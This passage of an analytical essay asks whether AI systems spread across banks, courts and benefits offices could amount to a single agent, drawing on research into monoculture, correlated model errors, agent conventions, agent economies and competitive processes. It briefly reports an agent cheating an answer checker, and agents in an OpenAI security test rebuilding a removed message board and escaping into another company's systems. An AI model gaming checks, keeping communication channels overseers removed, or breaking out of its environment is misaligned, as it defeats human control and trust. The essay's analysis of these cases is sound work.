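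We can't tell whether AI systems form an agent by counting the offices, banks and courts that use them. The lysine cartel was much closer to being one agent than a holiday traffic jam is, though a jam may affect more people and can last much longer than any one car stays in it.

### When institutions share a model

Many institutions buy AI from the same few companies, so the parts of a civilisational agent might be copies of one model. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that people can end up worse off when many firms adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than anything the firms used before, because all the firms make the same mistakes.

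Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public rankings of language models. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer among the questions that both got wrong.

| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
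| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as expected, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If this continues, an institution that uses a second model to check the first will learn less from the check as both models improve. The Gradient Institute points out that when several AI agents fail in the same way, a supervisor may think they have checked the work and agreed.

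Some of this similarity may come from the questions. Suppose two models each get 80% of their answers right. If their answers are independent, we might expect both to be right or both to be wrong on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the questions. But suppose that both models always get the easy half of the questions right and that each gets 60% of the hard half right. Each still averages 80%. They now match on all the easy questions and on 52% of the hard ones (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which makes 76% overall. The extra eight points come entirely from the mix of questions.

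Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted data from the same two rankings for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. But this adjustment can remove too much agreement, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between them shrank to noise, but they reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

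*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations call for similar caution, because any sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something surprising happens.

Models can also make people's work more alike in some ways but not others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied code from data-science contests in the years when AI assistants spread. Many more programmers began seeding their random number generators with 42, an arbitrary default, but their approaches to the problems stayed as varied as before.

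### Why similar behaviour is not coordination

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, recount the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom one employer after another turned down. Behm eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected a mental health condition. To the applicant, this looks just like a blacklist. But employers who keep a blacklist communicate, so if one of them hired a banned person by mistake, another could call to complain. Copies of a hiring test don't communicate, so if one employer had dropped the test, the others would have gone on using theirs.

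A thousand benefits offices that run the same ranking model would not count as one agent just because their copies have similar goals. The copies might all rank claimants with several past employers last, which could look planned in the national figures. But they don't share information, coordinate or respond together. If Nevada fixed its copy, for example, Ohio's copy would not change to compensate.

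How much harm monoculture does is a separate question. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of the applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture affects who ends up without one but not how many people do. They also think monoculture could make discrimination easier to find, since there is only one ranking to inspect.

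Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran an experiment that separates similarity from coordination. They asked people and 16 language models for simple answers, such as the name of a city. Some participants were rewarded for giving the same answer as a partner they couldn't contact, and others for giving a different answer. When rewarded for matching, language models matched their own copies 72% of the time, compared with 31% for pairs of people. When rewarded for differing, the models still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people.

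The models adjusted to the reward, so copies can coordinate to some extent without communicating, which could matter if they ever had a reason to act together in secret. But they were much worse than people at doing different things from one another. A large agent needs its parts to do this all the time, just as an ant colony needs its ants to go after different pieces of food.

The environment can also make copies stop acting alike. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), the models acting for shippers made extremely similar choices on the first day. Prices, capacities and ratings then changed in response, and whether the choices stayed similar depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part.

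Copies would have more in common if their developer kept retraining them on records from all its customers. A trick that worked in one office could reach every other office with the next update. The copies would share information and might, over several updates, develop a joint response to new rules. But every update would pass through a single company, which would be a centre of control with human staff who could inspect or cancel it.

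### When AI agents deal with each other

AI agents increasingly affect each other directly, by exchanging messages and making deals. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 copies of a language model play a game. Two copies, paired at random, each chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy had a record of only its own last five games, and the instructions didn't mention a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round.

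A group could also favour a letter that its members did not favour individually. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) extended this by varying the number of agents from two to a million. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, describes a game in which agents chose between the words "straight" and "gay". Individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more settled on "gay", which nobody could have predicted by testing one agent, or even five.

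These groups end up with a shared preference that nobody chose. Such a convention closely resembles what premise 5 describes, but it can coordinate millions of people without being a goal. Swedes had driven on the left for generations when the whole country switched to the right on 3 September 1967, and the old convention did not return. Ashery and colleagues found that a committed minority of agents could likewise replace a group's convention with a new one.

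Agents that buy and sell for people will have more to disagree about than letters. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of digital markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Such an economy is intentional if people design it, and emergent if it grows out of everyone's separate decisions to use agents. It is permeable if events inside it can affect the ordinary economy and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for one that is emergent and highly permeable.

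In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, two people's assistants want the same holiday flat on the same dates. One gives way in return for virtual currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. Millions of such deals might use flats very efficiently, but the assistants would still have opposed goals. Tomašev and colleagues add that perhaps nobody could see the state of the whole system. Such an economy would be more like the wheat market than a firm.

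An emergent economy of AI agents could do serious damage even if it isn't a single agent. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, for example, automated trading sent American share prices plunging within minutes. Some researchers have also proposed "mission economies", markets that people would design so that agents work towards a collective goal. These would be more unified than an emergent economy, but people would have chosen the goal.

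In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes how an emergent economy would have going prices and standard terms that nobody had authorised. Someone who tells an AI agent to book a hotel authorises that deal, but not the prices and terms that thousands of agents settle on through their deals. People may not notice that the terms are bad for them. In a trial by Anthropic, agents traded second-hand goods for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $65 with a stronger model and $38 with a weaker one. Employees with the weaker model rated their deals as almost equally fair.

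Good communication doesn't guarantee a common goal either. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on mathematical problems and could use a public forum, private messages and a shared library. One agent found a way to cheat the system that checked their answers. Cheating emerged in the group and other agents then challenged it, both without outside intervention.

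The closest thing so far to a united group of AI agents appeared in a security test at OpenAI. In another essay from 2026, *AI: the swarm is here*, Baronchelli describes how the agents found they could leave each other messages. They shared what they learned and divided up the work. When OpenAI removed their message board, they made another. They also got out of the test environment and into another company's systems.

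These agents seem to have met all four conditions to some degree, without a commander. Baronchelli sees no evidence that they were conscious, and calls it coordination, "not an awakening". So unity among AI agents doesn't seem to require conscious experience. But people had given them all the same task, solving the test, and OpenAI had weakened their usual refusals. The agents in a country's benefits offices, banks and courts have different owners and different tasks, and usually no place to leave messages for each other.

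### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

Institutions may be under the same pressure even if their AI systems have no contact with each other. In March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or system causes it. In one kind, companies automate their work and trade more and more with other automated companies, until together they need nothing from outside to keep producing.

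Critch calls what drives these stories a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters which actors carry out which parts. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that roles and market structure account for the outcome better than the choices of particular firms do.

Suppose ten banks of equal size have staff review every loan that their software refuses. The reviews are expensive, so banks that do them lose a fifth of their customers each year to any bank that doesn't. If one bank stops, the share of customers whose bank does reviews falls from 90% to 72% after a year, 58% after two and 46% after three. If a regulator then closes the first bank to stop, another bank has the same reason to stop the next day.

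This process has persistence and even some plasticity, so refusing loans without review could count as a de facto goal of the whole industry. But the banks are rivals, and none of them acts for the sake of that outcome. A single agent, unlike such a process, will accept a loss in one part for a greater gain elsewhere. The lysine companies did this when they agreed to buy from each other, but no bank would close so that the other nine could go on refusing loans more cheaply.

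Shareholders also need to live in the society that their companies are changing, so a critic might ask why they would let things go so far. An owner who acts alone loses customers, but the owners could support a law that requires every bank to do reviews. All the banks' costs would rise together, and the slide would stop. Stopping it is harder between countries, because no government can make such a law for all of them.

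Competition seems more likely than any other source of unity to push many institutions in the same direction for a long time. It explains how a society could keep returning to an outcome that nobody chose. But it does so without producing an agent, so it supports the worry behind premise 5 better than the premise itself.

### Whether humans and AI could merge into one individual

Separate living things have sometimes merged into a larger one. The mitochondria that supply our cells with energy, for example, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have asked whether humans and AI could merge in a similar way. They suggest that AI could become a core part of an "emerging collective individual" rather than a separate agent, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025).

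Rainey (2026) argues in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that natural selection can act on combinations of humans and AI only if the combinations differ from each other, reproduce, and pass on their organisation to their descendants. Rainey considers three ways this could happen.

- A lasting AI system might shape which humans do well without reproducing itself. This would change human evolution but create no new individual.
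- AI systems that copy themselves and evolve might become as dependent on humans as humans are on them.
- Parents might pass on AI to their children. In Rainey's example, institutions make sure that every child receives an AI system based on the ones its parents used.

Businesses already differ and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey thinks AI could change this if a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions became software that others could copy. Suppose the imagined benefits office has software that trains its staff, sets its procedures and ranks its claims. Another state copies the whole system and hires new people to work with it. The new office would resemble the old one much as a child resembles a parent. If states kept copying whichever offices had the best figures, selection would favour staff who follow the software and software that produces good figures.

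This could give the parts a common goal that no designer had in mind. When cells joined together into animals, most of them lost the ability to reproduce on their own, so they could succeed only if the animal did. Rainey warns that humans, despite having built the AI, could end up like mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but no longer control it.

The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey doesn't predict any of this. The proposal is also hard to use in support of premise 5. Selection needs a population of competing individuals, so it would tend to produce many human–AI firms or offices, each perhaps more unified than any firm today. A civilisation has few rivals and no offspring, and selection can't shape something that exists only once. At best, the proposal explains how a civilisation could come to contain many new, competing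 agents.

### What depends on calling it an agent

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count some AI systems as a fourth actor in society. Under their less demanding test, something is an actor when others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily get round it. A bank responds to a program this way when it freezes an account the program has flagged, as do drivers when they follow a navigation app. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also list features that make an AI system likely to pass, such as being hard to understand and hard to remove.

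A traffic light comes close to passing the basic test, because drivers have to obey it and can't easily avoid it. The extra features rule it out, but they describe how much a system matters and how hard it is to control, not whether it has a goal. The test can therefore identify systems that regulators should watch, but it can't identify agents in List's sense.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also exclude markets, media and cultures, because these have no clear boundaries and nobody can trace a decision to them. By that standard, a particular fraud detector could be an actor, but all the AI in a country's institutions together would be more like a market.

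Calling the whole system an agent affects what people try to do about it. If it is an agent, it makes sense to align it (give it better goals), deter it or bargain with it. All three depend on its unity. Aligning it requires a goal that engineers can change and that the other parts will then follow. A threat works only if something can understand it and hold back every part, as a board can when a regulator threatens to fine the firm. A bargain needs someone who can make promises for the whole, and at present nobody can do that for all the AI in American institutions.

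If the systems together form a process rather than an agent, it makes more sense to change the incentives, for instance with a law on loan reviews or a different way of counting abandoned appeals. Treating the process as an agent would waste time searching for someone to negotiate with. But if the systems do form an agent, treating it as a process could be worse, because a government that reformed one sector at a time would keep failing if the agent could move its activity to the next sector.

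Officials could look for evidence that the systems act together by changing a rule in only some places. Suppose a state has a hundred benefits offices and stops counting abandoned appeals as closed in ten of them, chosen at random. If competition or shared software explains the long waits, waits should shrink in those ten offices and stay about the same in the other ninety. If waits grew in the other ninety, or the same claimants suddenly had trouble with their banks, that would be a first sign of a joint response. Officials would still have to rule out ordinary causes, such as managers moving staff between offices.

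Talk of agents can also hide the people responsible. The newsletter Contraptions reports that some commentators described the OpenAI incident as the start of a machine civilisation, while sceptics saw an ordinary security failure, with badly isolated software and excessive permissions. Both descriptions may fit parts of what happened, but the sceptics' description draws attention to the people who set up the test. Farrell and Shalizi, who deny that institutions have intentions, would probably prefer the sceptics' description. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* similarly recommends learning from earlier social technologies over worrying about superintelligent agents.

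Attributing outcomes to processes can also hide the people who made the decisions. A chief executive who blames "market forces" for the end of loan reviews still chose to end them, and a minister who could have required reviews chose not to. Baronchelli therefore suggests asking whether someone harmed by the combined effect of many agents can reach a person with the authority to remedy the harm. In the benefits office, that official would need the power to reopen an abandoned file and change how the software counts it.
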